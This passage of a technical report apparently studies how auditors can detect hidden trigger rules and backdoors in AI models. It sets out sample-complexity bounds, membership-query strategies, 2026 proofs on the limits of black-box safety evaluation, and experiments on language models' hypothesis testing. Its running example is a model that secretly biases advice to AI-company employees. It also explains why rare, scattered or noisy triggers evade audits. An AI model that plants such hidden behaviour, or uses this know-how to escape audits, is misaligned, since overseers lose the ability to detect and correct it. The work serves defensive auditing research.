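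The prior comes from a grammar, a set of steps for building formulas. Each formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of feature values joined by "and". Each step is a choice of whether to add another alternative, whether to add another feature to the current one, which feature to add, or which value that feature should have. A formula's prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices, averaged over all the values those probabilities could take. A longer formula needs more choices, so its prior falls roughly exponentially with its length.

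With four features available, a one-literal rule is tens of thousands of times more probable than a four-literal rule that uses each feature once. The prior also favours reusing a feature over adding a new one, so a four-literal rule that uses one feature twice is nearly three times as probable as one that uses four different features.

The examples then change these probabilities:

P(rule given examples) ∝ P(rule) × e^(−bQ)

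Q is the number of examples the rule gets wrong, and b sets how reluctant the learner is to dismiss an example as a fluke. Goodman and colleagues applied this model to the nine labelled objects from the classic 1978 task. When b is 1, the two leading rules each have one literal and get two objects wrong. When b is 6, the leading rule has four literals and gets all nine right. Showing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N. An auditor who reasoned this way would need repeated evidence of the exceptions before replacing a simple rule with a longer one.

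Rational Rules predicts the classic order of difficulty for the six types when b is 3. When b is 1, it predicts that Type II is harder than Types III to V, as it was in the experiment with colours, though Goodman and colleagues don't know whether the match is a coincidence. The table compares the measures with the errors students made in the replication by Nosofsky and colleagues.

| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
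|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per student | 4 | 13 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 57 |
| Feldman's original counts | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest formula | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest formula with exclusive-or | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Algebraic complexity | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Uncertainty, best features (bits) | 1 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3 |
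| Rational Rules, predicted errors | 0% | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% | 48% |

Six types are too few to distinguish between measures that get the order roughly right. Goodman and colleagues also ran a test closer to an audit, with seven features and 128 objects. Students saw three to six positive examples and two negative ones, then classified all 128 objects. Most relied on rules with one or two features. One student's answers matched a one-feature rule 97% of the time, although that rule contradicted one of the five examples on the screen. Another one-feature rule fitted all five.

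### The same order without any rules

*Exemplar theories* explain these results without formulas. They propose that people store the examples they have seen and judge a new object by its similarity to them. In Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, as Vigo describes it, similarity falls exponentially with the number of mismatched features, and each feature counts for more if the person attends to it. Leaving aside any bias towards one answer, the probability of saying "yes" is:

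(total similarity to stored members) ÷ (total similarity to all stored objects)

Suppose someone has stored all eight objects with their labels, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. The table shows how often this person would classify the objects correctly, first with attention spread equally over the three features, then with the same total attention divided in the best way for each type.

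| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 83% | 72% | 78% | 79% | 73% | 65% |
| Best attention | 99% | 85% | 78% | 79% | 75% | 65% |

Dividing attention equally reproduces the order of difficulty from the experiment with colours, and dividing it in the best way reproduces the classic order. The calculation doesn't use a formula or its length. Parity is hardest in this calculation because every object's nearest neighbours are all in the other category.

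Aitkin and Feldman reply that in exemplar theories any effect of complexity is a by-product that depends heavily on the choice of parameters, whereas algebraic complexity has no parameters to adjust. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also report that algebraic complexity fits the data on Feldman's wider set of rules better than ALCOVE, a neural-network model that stores examples, does. But the order of difficulty of the six types doesn't show that people find long formulas hard, since similarity predicts the same order. If similarity is the real cause, a long hidden rule could be easy to learn when the inputs that trigger it resemble one another.

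### Whose vocabulary the formula uses

All measures based on formulas or features start from a fixed list of features. The researcher supplies this list in an experiment, but in an audit the model may represent its inputs with features that are not on the auditor's list.

In the running example, the auditor's features are A (the user works at an AI company), R (the topic is regulation) and L (the conversation is long). Suppose AI-company employees usually ask the model about regulation and other people usually don't. Training might then give the model a single internal feature, U, for an unexpected combination of user and topic. U is true when an AI-company employee asks about another subject, or when anyone else asks about regulation. The auditor has never thought of U. The table counts the literals in the same hidden rules when they are written in the auditor's vocabulary and in the model's,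 using only "and", "or" and "not".

| Hidden rule | Auditor's features: A, R, L | Model's features: U, R, L |
|---|---|---|
| The user works at an AI company | 1 | 4 |
| Exactly one of A and R is true | 4 | 1 |
| Conjunction of A, R and L | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of A, R and L | 10 | 4 |

Writing parity with U in place of A and R shortens it from ten literals to four, because it becomes "U and not L, or L and not U". But the auditor's simplest rule, "the user works at an AI company", gets longer, because the model's features don't include A and the rule has to be written as "U and not R, or R and not U".

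Logic alone doesn't determine which vocabulary is right, since we can define A in terms of U as easily as U in terms of A. Goodman and colleagues see the same problem with continuous features, where a boundary that is simple in one pair of measurements can be complicated in another. They compare it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green".

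Anyone who predicts that complex rules resist audits must therefore say whose features they are counting. The auditor's features determine how long a correct report has to be, while the model's own features may determine how easily training produces the rule. Any guarantee about how many tests an auditor needs that depends on the rule's description length also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the rule. A mechanistic auditor who finds that U alone controls the bias has found a one-literal rule, but still has to work out what U means.

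An auditor's vocabulary can also grow. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each concept a person learns becomes a building block for later ones. Someone who knows that "daxes" are red squares might learn "fuzzy dax" more easily than "fuzzy red square". An auditor who works out what U means in one model can add it to the checklist for the next.

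## Mathematical results on how many tests an auditor needs

Once an auditor has chosen a vocabulary for describing rules, the length of a rule's description gives a number of examples that is enough to find the rule, or one very close to it. That number is for an auditor who has to work with whatever examples turn up. Some of the rules that are hardest to find in a log are the easiest to find when the auditor can choose which inputs to test.

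### How many supplied examples are enough

Suppose an auditor has a log of conversations, each correctly labelled "normal" or "biased", and a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. The auditor crosses out every candidate that contradicts the log and reports any that is left. The danger is that a wrong rule survives by luck. The *Occam bound*, a standard result in learning theory, gives a length of log that makes this unlikely:

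m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the largest error the auditor will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. "Error" means the share of conversations, drawn from the same distribution as the log, on which the reported rule is wrong.

The proof starts with a rule whose error is greater than ε. Such a rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

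A rule that takes d bits to write down is one of about 2^d candidates, so ln|H| is about 0.69d and the number of examples grows linearly with description length. At 5% error and 95% confidence, about 199 examples are enough for a 10-bit rule and 615 for a 40-bit rule, with each extra bit adding about 14.

The number of examples an auditor needs also grows slowly with the number of candidate features. If the rule is a conjunction of three conditions and there are 20 candidate features, 243 examples are enough. For a list fifty times as long, with 1,000 features, about twice as many examples (481) are enough.

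The bound depends on the number of candidate rules, so it can rank kinds of rules differently than a count of literals would. With 20 features there are 2^20 possible parities, because each feature is either in the rule or out of it, and 3^20 conjunctions, because each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. The bound is 338 examples for the parities and 500 for the conjunctions, although people find parity much harder to learn. An auditor who includes both kinds of rules among the candidates still needs only 500.

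How rarely a rule fires affects the number of examples an auditor needs far more than the rule's complexity does. The guess "this model has no hidden rule" is wrong only when the rule fires, so for a rare rule it meets a 5% error standard. In the uneven traffic of the running example, the conjunction of all three features fires once in half a million conversations. To exclude the guess that nothing is hidden, the auditor has to set the allowed error rate ε below two in a million. At one in a million, a 10-bit rule needs 9.9 million examples and a 40-bit rule needs 30.7 million. Going from 10 bits to 40 triples the number of examples, while tightening ε from 5% to one in a million multiplies it by 50,000.

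All these figures are numbers of tests that are sufficient, but an auditor may need fewer. The figures also do not apply if the true rule is not on the list.

### Enough examples but too much computing

The Occam bound does not include the time needed to check the candidates. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) studies rules that depend on at most k of N features, combined in any way. The obvious method is to check, for every set of k features, whether some rule over them fits all the labels. Choosing three features from 1,000 gives 166 million sets, which a computer can check. For ten features, the Occam bound is only about 15,300 examples, but there are 2.6 × 10^23 sets to check.

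Vardi proves that no method can be much faster than the obvious one in general, provided that a problem called *learning with errors* is hard. That problem is to tell noisy linear equations about a secret apart from random numbers, and much of modern cryptography relies on its difficulty. The obvious method takes time roughly equal to N raised to a multiple of k. Under Vardi's assumption, a faster method could reduce that exponent only by a factor that grows very slowly with k and N. This holds even if the learner may return any working predictor and doesn't have to name the features. But the result is about the hardest distribution of inputs and describes growth as N increases, so it doesn't give a figure for any particular audit.

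The assumption is also unproven, and researchers are still finding new attacks on related problems. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* (December 2026) describes a theoretical attack by Anthropic on two encryption methods from the same family, though running it would take a "galactic" amount of computing power.

Noise in the labels can turn finding a parity rule from an easy computation into one that nobody knows how to do. Without noise, each example gives an equation about which features belong to the rule. For instance, if a conversation with only features A and R is biased, exactly one of A and R belongs to the rule. For a parity over some of 20 features, 30 random examples almost always give enough equations to determine the rule, and a computer can solve them instantly.

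Solving the equations means adding them together, which also adds up their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of ten equations is right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the difficulty of learning parity with noise a foundational assumption in cryptography. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) states the assumption that no efficient learner, given random noisy examples, can predict the noiseless parity noticeably better than guessing.

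This becomes a serious obstacle only when the parity could involve many features. An auditor who suspects a parity of three features out of 20 has 1,140 sets to try. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* states that trying every set of k features out of n takes around (n/k)^k steps, and presents a faster method for cases where few labels are wrong.

The difficulty also depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose a model with a parity rule gives biased advice in 30% of the conversations where the rule is true, and never otherwise. If the rule is true in half of all conversations, about 41% of the "normal" labels are wrong, but every "biased" label is correct. The auditor can discard the normal conversations and solve the equations from the biased ones. The problem is hard when a model also misbehaves while its rule is false, like the one CrowdStrike tested,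 which sometimes wrote insecure code without any trigger words.

### Letting the auditor choose the tests

Now suppose the auditor can make membership queries, and that the model responds consistently.

A rule that is a conjunction of k features, each independently present in half of all inputs, fires on average on one random test in 2^k. For k = 10 that is one in 1,024, and the auditor needs about 3,070 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the rule fire at least once. The auditor can then take the input that made it fire and flip each candidate feature in turn, restoring it before flipping the next. If a flip stops the rule from firing, that feature is part of the rule, and its original value shows whether the rule needs it to be present or absent. With 20 candidate features, this takes only 20 more tests.

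With 1,000 candidate features, the auditor can flip many at once. If the bias remains, none of the flipped features matters. If it disappears, at least one does, and the auditor can repeatedly halve the group to find it. This method would find all ten conditions in roughly 100 tests.

Nearly all the tests are spent finding the first input that triggers the rule, and sometimes the auditor can avoid this search. If the rule only requires features to be present, a single conversation with all the candidate features will trigger it. This fails when the rule requires some features to be absent, or when the features can't occur together. If the auditor doesn't know whether each of the ten features must be present or absent, every input has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one.

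A parity rule over some of n features takes far fewer tests to find. It fires on half of all inputs, and an auditor who knows that the rule is a parity or the negation of one needs only n + 1 tests. The first test can use any input. Each of the others flips one feature of that input, and the feature belongs to the rule exactly when the flip changes the answer. For 20 features, that is 21 tests. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because there are 2^21 possible rules (2^20 parities and their negations) and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number remaining.

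A conjunction takes many tests to find because the results are so predictable. A test of a ten-feature conjunction comes back normal 1,023 times out of 1,024, and the auditor learns almost nothing from a normal result. By comparison, a test of a parity excludes half the candidates whenever the result could go either way.

### Why parity changes from hard to easy

The table compares what an auditor can learn about feature A from a log with what the auditor can learn by flipping A. All combinations of features are equally likely.

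| Hidden rule | Biased when A is present | Biased when A is absent | Flips of A that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Conjunction of three features | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Parity of three features | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Conjunction of ten features | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Parity of ten features | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Someone who reads a log can compare the first two columns. For parity they are identical, so the correlation between A and the bias is zero. Looking at combinations of features doesn't help either, unless the combination includes every feature in the rule. But flipping any one of those features always changes the answer, so two tests that differ only in A are enough to show that A matters.

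When the hidden rule is a conjunction, the bias appears only if several features are all present. Each feature correlates weakly with the bias, and every biased conversation in the log contains all of them. Flipping one feature of a randomly chosen input usually doesn't change whether the bias appears, because another required feature is missing.

A parity rule is hidden this completely in a log only when the rule's features are evenly split. In the uneven traffic of the running example, where one user in a thousand works at an AI company, the parity rule produces bias in 79% of those users' conversations and 21% of everyone else's. A log with enough AI-company employees would show the difference clearly.

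The n + 1 figure also holds only if the auditor knows the rule is a parity. In the running example, removing features one at a time could not distinguish parity from the conjunction, but testing random inputs can. The two rules disagree on three of the eight rows, so seven random tests have a 96% chance of including at least one disagreement.

More generally, an auditor can use the flips to form a guess and then check it on fresh random inputs. If the guess is wrong on more than 5% of inputs, 60 checks will reveal an error with 95% probability. For 20 features, identifying and confirming a parity therefore takes 81 tests. But the auditor has to think of parity, and the experiments with human volunteers suggest that few people will.

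An auditor who chooses the inputs can also overcome the noise that makes parity so hard to learn from a log. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, at random and independently each time. The auditor can run each of the 21 tests nine times and take the majority answer. This takes 189 tests and gives about a 98% chance that all 21 majority answers are right. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the auditor would need to vary the wording between repeats.

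In practice, an auditor can't always flip a single feature of a conversation without affecting others. Changing a user's employer, for example, may also change how a reader interprets the rest of the message. Nor will any series of flips test a feature that the auditor hasn't listed.

### Detecting a trigger of known rarity

Three papers from 2026 prove limits on audits directly. The simplest limit depends on the firing rate alone. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the tests. The chance that m random tests all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, so the auditor has at least a 1 − η chance of hitting it after

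m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. For a trigger that fires once in a thousand tests, that is 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. Srivastava's theorem presents this as the number an auditor requires, but the proof shows that it is sufficient. The difference hardly matters here, since the exact minimum for 95% is 2,995.

This is the Occam bound without the complexity term. A long rule and a short one that fire equally often are equally hard to detect by random testing, as long as the auditor recognises the bad behaviour when it appears. If the trigger is present in one in a thousand conversations and the model misbehaves in only 30% of those, the effective rate is three in ten thousand and the auditor needs 9,986 tests. For the conjunction that fires once in half a million conversations, the auditor needs about 1.5 million tests even if the model misbehaves every time.

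Srivastava also asks how badly an auditor might misjudge the risk in deployment, where the trigger may be much more common than in testing. Imagine two models, one safe and one with the trigger. If none of the tests hits the trigger, their answers are identical, and whatever estimate the auditor gives must be wrong for at least one of them. The average error is therefore at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

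Here δ is the trigger's firing rate in deployment (not the failure probability in the Occam bound), and L is the extra harm when it fires, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the trigger fires on one test in a thousand but on half of all inputs in deployment, and causes the maximum harm. After 100 random tests, the auditor's estimate of the risk will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models.

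Srivastava constructs triggers for which choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help. A random function scatters the trigger inputs so evenly that, until a test hits one, earlier answers reveal nothing about where they are. The chance of hitting one in m tests is therefore at most mε, whatever the auditor's strategy.

A simple rule can be just as hard to detect. With the ten-feature conjunction whose required values are unknown, an auditor has the same chance of a first hit in m tests, at most m in 1,024. After one hit on the conjunction, the auditor can work out the rest of the rule by flipping features, while a hit on a scattered trigger doesn't help the auditor find the next one. The function in Srivastava's construction needs m coefficients to withstand m tests, so it gets longer as m grows. In these two cases, detection time depends on how rare the trigger is, and the rule's complexity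 determines how much work remains after the first hit.

### Searching among many similar candidates

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) starts from a list of candidates instead of a firing rate. It studies reinforcement learning, where a *policy* determines what an agent does in each situation, or *state*. Many policies can earn the same reward but behave differently in a few states. The auditor knows the deployed policy is one of M equally likely candidates, and can query any state to see exactly what the policy does there.

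The result depends on a number b. In every state there is a standard response, and at most b of the M candidates depart from it. A query can therefore expose at most b candidates. After n queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right policy is at most

(nb + 1) / M

This is because n queries can expose at most nb candidates. The deployed policy is one of these with probability at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it. Otherwise, every answer has been standard and the auditor can only guess among the remaining candidates, of which there are at least M − nb. This guess accounts for the 1 in the formula. With 1,024 candidates and b = 1, the auditor needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success.

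The limit restricts how many candidates can share a departure from the standard response, but a single candidate may depart from it in many states. In one of Shihab and colleagues' constructions, a starting point leads to M long corridors, and each policy behaves unusually all along its own corridor. The auditor still has to check the corridors one by one.

If the auditor knows the ten features but not their required values, the ten-feature conjunction fits this theorem exactly. There are 1,024 candidate rules, and each input triggers only one of them. An auditor who never repeats an input needs 972 tests for a 95% chance of finding the rule. The earlier figure of 3,070 was higher because random tests can repeat inputs.

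An audit can be easy even when there are many candidates. Shihab and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses an 8 × 8 grid between opposite corners by a shortest path. There are 3,432 such paths, more than three times as many candidates as in the previous example, but the auditor needs only 14 queries. Half the paths start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer excludes half of them. The auditor then follows the agent's choices to the end, using one query per move. Parity is also easy to test, because a single answer can exclude half the candidates.

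Noise makes the search much longer. Suppose the policy picks a certain action 50% of the time in every candidate state except one, where it picks it 52% of the time. With 64 candidate states, Shihab and colleagues put the number of samples needed to detect the anomaly on the order of 160,000. The auditor has to spread the samples over all 64 states, and each sample gives very little information about a two-percentage-point difference. Doubling the difference would cut the number of samples needed to a quarter.

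A developer could also reduce the number of distinct candidates before the audit begins. Shihab and colleagues prove that a training penalty for departing from a trusted reference policy does this. On a 6 × 6 grid, a moderate penalty cuts 252 possible paths to 16, and a stronger one leaves only the reference path. The penalty is useful only if someone has already established that the reference is safe.

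### Looking for a trigger with the whole network in hand

The limits so far apply to behavioural audits. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, assumes the auditor can see every weight of the network and studies how much computation it takes to decide whether a trigger exists. Wurm defines a trigger as a set of fixed values for a known part of the input, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of an image, that forces the network to give a particular answer whatever the rest of the input contains.

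That question is whether some trigger makes the network give the target answer on every input carrying it. It has two layers, "some trigger" and "every input", and computer scientists classify problems by layers of this kind.

- In *NP* problems, someone who knows that the answer is "yes" can prove it with a solution that is quick to check, like a completed sudoku.
- In *co-NP* problems, it is the answer "no" that has a quick proof. "Is this network safe on all inputs in this range?" is an example, because one unsafe input settles it.
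- *Σ2P* problems put one layer on top of the other. Someone can propose a trigger, but checking the proposal means showing that it works on every input, which is itself a co-NP problem.

Wurm proves that finding triggers is *Σ2P-complete*, which means that it is one of the hardest problems in the class Σ2P. Problems in this class involve finding a choice that works against every possible response, such as a chess move that wins whatever the opponent replies.

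Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle known to be Σ2P-complete into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether one group of true-or-false variables can be set so that a formula is true however the others are set. The network counts how many clauses of the formula's negation hold, and the trigger covers the inputs for the first group. A trigger exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding triggers would solve the puzzle quickly.

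Existing tools can verify a network's robustness, meaning that its answer stays the same throughout a range of inputs. These tools solve co-NP problems. Wurm shows that no procedure can find every trigger by calling such a tool a modest number of times, unless two levels of the classification are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some search over candidate triggers is therefore unavoidable. A patch of 20 on-or-off values has about a million candidates, each needing its own check.

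Wurm also suggests why some detectors raise false alarms. To speed up the search, these detectors let each trigger value vary continuously between off and on. In one of Wurm's examples, neither "on" nor "off" produces the target answer, but a value of one half does, because the network then registers the feature as neither present nor absent. The detector therefore reports a trigger that no real input could contain.

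The definition differs from that of a hidden rule in two ways. It doesn't require the network to behave normally without the trigger, so a network that always gives the target answer meets it. It also excludes a parity rule if the patch leaves out any feature the rule uses, because changing that feature still flips the answer.

Cryptographers have proved impossibility results of another kind: under standard assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect.

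### Worst cases and ordinary models

These theorems show that hard cases exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Wurm notes that a Σ2P-complete problem may have easy instances. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. Shihab and colleagues describe their corridors as a deliberate construction.

The assumption most likely to fail in a real model is that it behaves exactly like a safe one until the whole condition is met. If the behaviour instead gets stronger as prompts come closer to meeting the condition, an auditor can use those increases to guide the search. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses this approach to estimate the probability of two rare faults, extremely long answers and extreme repetition. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour, generates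 variations on them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold in each of three rounds, the estimated probability that a random prompt passes all three is one in a thousand. The method produced its estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

Answer length suits this method because a fairly long answer is a step towards a very long one. A planted conjunction might offer no such steps, but it would if the bias grew slightly stronger with each condition met. An auditor who could measure that strength reliably could then find a whole ten-feature rule in 21 tests, by testing any starting input and then flipping each of 20 candidate features once. If the model showed no bias until all ten conditions held, the auditor would need around 3,070 tests just to see the bias once.

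## Experiments with language models searching for hidden rules

Language models now do some of the investigating in audits. GPT-6 Astra searched the stroke models for planted subgroups, and another language model read the outputs of the coding model that inserted vulnerabilities in multi-agent settings. We therefore need to know which rules are hard for language models to find, which may differ from those that are hard for people. A language model can run thousands of tests without tiring, but it may choose them badly.

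### Longer rules and supplied examples

The experiment closest to Feldman's is by Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*. They gave language models 20 labelled examples of an invented word, "bnik", and asked them to label a new case. One example might be that Alice has 3 of 10 apples and does not have "bnik of the apples". Half the examples in every prompt were positive, so every rule appeared to apply equally often.

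Complexity here is the number of operators in the shortest formula for the rule. "Less than 5" has one operator, while "between 5 and 10" has three (two comparisons and an "and"). Average accuracy fell from 90% on rules with one operator to 74% on rules with five for Qwen2-72B, the largest model in the study, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would score 50%. The other two models also got worse as rules got longer. The trend was statistically significant for every model except Qwen2-72B, for which it narrowly missed significance.

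Part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic rather than just longer rules. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025) counts multiplication as an operator. Its rules with two operators compare a number with a fraction of the total, as in "more than half", and some of its rules with five operators involve two fractions. The thesis also reports that a model learned "more than" better than "less than", although their formulas are the same length.

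Wang and colleagues left out any rule that almost always agreed with a simpler one, because a model that had learned only the simpler rule would have scored nearly as well. That was sensible for their purposes, but an audit is especially likely to miss a hidden rule of this kind.

Checking whether a system has found the exact rule avoids this problem. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) makes this check on a specialised network that reads labelled examples and outputs a logical formula. The hidden rules used 12 features and consisted of one to four alternatives joined by "or", each with one to three conditions joined by "and".

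| Hidden rule | Literals | Exact rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 1 | 99.5% |
| Conjunction of two conditions | 2 | 91.5% |
| Conjunction of three conditions | 3 | 81.7% |
| Four alternatives with one condition each | 4 | 34.2% |
| Four alternatives with three conditions each | 12 | 24.0% |

The number of alternatives matters more than the number of literals. Lengthening a rule with four alternatives from 4 literals to 12 lowers performance by only 10 percentage points. Going from a conjunction of three conditions to four separate alternatives adds one literal and lowers performance by 47 points. These results fit the mental-models account of human learning, in which difficulty depends on the number of separate possibilities, better than they fit Feldman's count of literals.

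Even when the network's formulas were wrong, they labelled 85% to 100% of cases correctly. Suppose the true rule is "A or B or C or D", all combinations are equally likely, and the reported rule leaves out D. The reported rule is wrong only when D is present alone, which happens in 1 case out of 16. It would score 94% in an audit that measured only predictions, although it omits one of the four triggers.

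### Correct labels and wrong rules

Loo and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave GPT-4 the 112 rules that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman had tested on people. They described each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and gave the correct labels after every set. GPT-4 only labelled objects in one experiment, but in another it also had to state the rule it was using. The table gives its accuracy over the last quarter of the objects and the share of rules for which its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one. The Bayesian learner is a program that searches for the most probable formula, much as Rational Rules does.

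| | Propositional rules (34) | Rules with quantifiers (78) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels, when it only labelled | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4's labels, when it also stated a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4's final rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |
| Bayesian learner's final rule equivalent to the true one | 82.4% | 22.7% |

On the 34 propositional rules, GPT-4 labelled objects at least as accurately as people, who scored 93%, but it stated a rule equivalent to the hidden one for only 15 of them.

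Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a wrong rule can still produce correct labels. For the rule "if it is a circle, it is blue", GPT-4 stated "rectangle or triangle", which misses the blue circles but still fits 93% of the labels. GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rules 96% of the time, so it was mostly applying what it had written down. But its labels were more accurate when it didn't have to state a rule. It may have sorted some objects on a basis it could not put into words, though the change of prompt could also have caused the difference.

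GPT-4 had particular trouble with exclusive-or rules. Loo and colleagues show three in a sample of its answers, and its final statements fit 74%, 71% and 53% of the labels. For "exactly one of circle and blue", it proposed circles that are large and green or medium and yellow. Two of the three rules are logically equivalent, so the sample has only two distinct exclusive-or rules. The Bayesian learner found an equivalent for all three, helped by an "if and only if" operator in its vocabulary. GPT-4 also failed on some much simpler rules, such as "blue or small".

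When the hidden rule contained a quantifier, none of GPT-4's final statements used one. GPT-4 tended to list features of the objects it had seen in the category. If a model misbehaves when the latest message is the longest so far, an auditor with the same habit might report a list of topics that happened to come up in long messages.

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) describes versions of GPT-3 that researchers trained to classify texts by rules such as how many times a certain word appears. The models could apply the rules but were poor at describing them. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that training may have added only a simple mapping from the network's final activations to a label, which the model had no way to describe. If so, asking a model about its own hidden rule could fail even when the model answers honestly.

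GPT-3 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models state rules much more reliably. In these experiments, though, the researchers supplied the examples, whereas an auditor usually has to choose what to test.

### Wason's task and the positive test strategy

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six people got it right on their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. A typical wrong guess is "even numbers going up by two". Someone with that idea may try 8, 10, 12 and become more confident when told it fits, without learning that 1, 2, 50 would also have fitted.

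Many psychologists called this *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1987 Klayman and Ha gave a more careful account. Testing cases that fit your guess, which they called a *positive test strategy*, is sometimes the right thing to do. As Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, explain, it depends on how the guess relates to the true rule:

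- If the guess is too narrow, only a case outside it can expose the error.
- If the guess is too broad, only a case inside it can.
- If the guess and the rule partly overlap, either kind of case may work.

In the running example, suppose the true rule is "the user works at an AI company" and the auditor's guess is "an AI-company employee asks about regulation". Every conversation that fits the guess will be biased, however many the auditor runs. An AI-company employee asking about cooking would reveal the mistake. Now suppose the true rule requires all three features and the guess is "the user works at an AI company". The same cooking conversation, if it is short, also reveals this mistake, because the answer is normal. This time it is a positive test, because the guess predicts bias.

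Negative tests don't always distinguish one rule from another. The auditor who mistook parity for a conjunction ran three, and all came back normal, as they would have under either rule.

### How language models choose their tests

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Wason's task to 11 language models, counting models with and without a reasoning mode separately. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each game began with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and three other rules. The model had 45 tests and stated its current guess after each one.

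Success at finding the rule ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are generous because a game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later changed its mind. All the models favoured tests that fitted their current guess, and those that did so less tended to succeed more. However, reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though it strengthened this preference, with the ratio of tests that did not fit the guess to tests that did falling from 0.50 to 0.14.

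Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a feature of an earlier example and test its opposite. The other was to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. With these instructions, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five models were mixed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, since the same models did better when the instructions changed how they tested.

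The experiment varies the type of rule but not its logical complexity, and short rules were sometimes hard to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% of rules about properties such as being prime or divisible by 3, but only 40% of rules about whether numbers are positive or negative. A model can miss a rule of the second kind when the starting triple also fits a narrower rule. For example, 97, 67 and 37 are all prime as well as positive. If the true rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime" and keeps testing primes, the answer will always be "yes", because every prime is positive. When Gemini had to look for both the rule and its opposite, its success on rules about sign rose to 93%, though this was in only 15 games.

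Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with categories. In one game, a model sees a bat, a bird and a tarsier. These are all vertebrates, but the hidden rule is that the three items are animals. The model proposes other sets of three and has up to 20 turns to find the rule. Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of 12 models, succeeded 75% of the time. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 41% of the time. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano succeeded only 12% of the time.

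The share of positive tests strongly predicted failure. It was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without reasoning. Each language model gave the yes-or-no answers in its own games and sometimes got them wrong, but these errors made little difference to the results. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that first guesses would usually be too narrow, which makes negative tests the right choice. Positive tests would be the right choice for an auditor whose guesses are usually too broad.

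Models failed in these games because a category narrower than the rule's fitted the examples they started with. Formula length can't explain the failures, since every rule names a single category. Auditors often start in a similar position, with one striking case of misbehaviour that has many incidental features.

### When "and" is harder than "or"

People usually learn conjunctions from labelled examples more easily than disjunctions, but disjunctions can be easier when people choose their own tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, showed adults and language models a machine and four objects, two of which could switch it on. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine needed both objects together, and under the disjunctive rule, either was enough. Participants tested any combinations they liked, then named the two objects and chose between the two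 rules. The table shows how many attempts identified both the objects and the rule correctly.

| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
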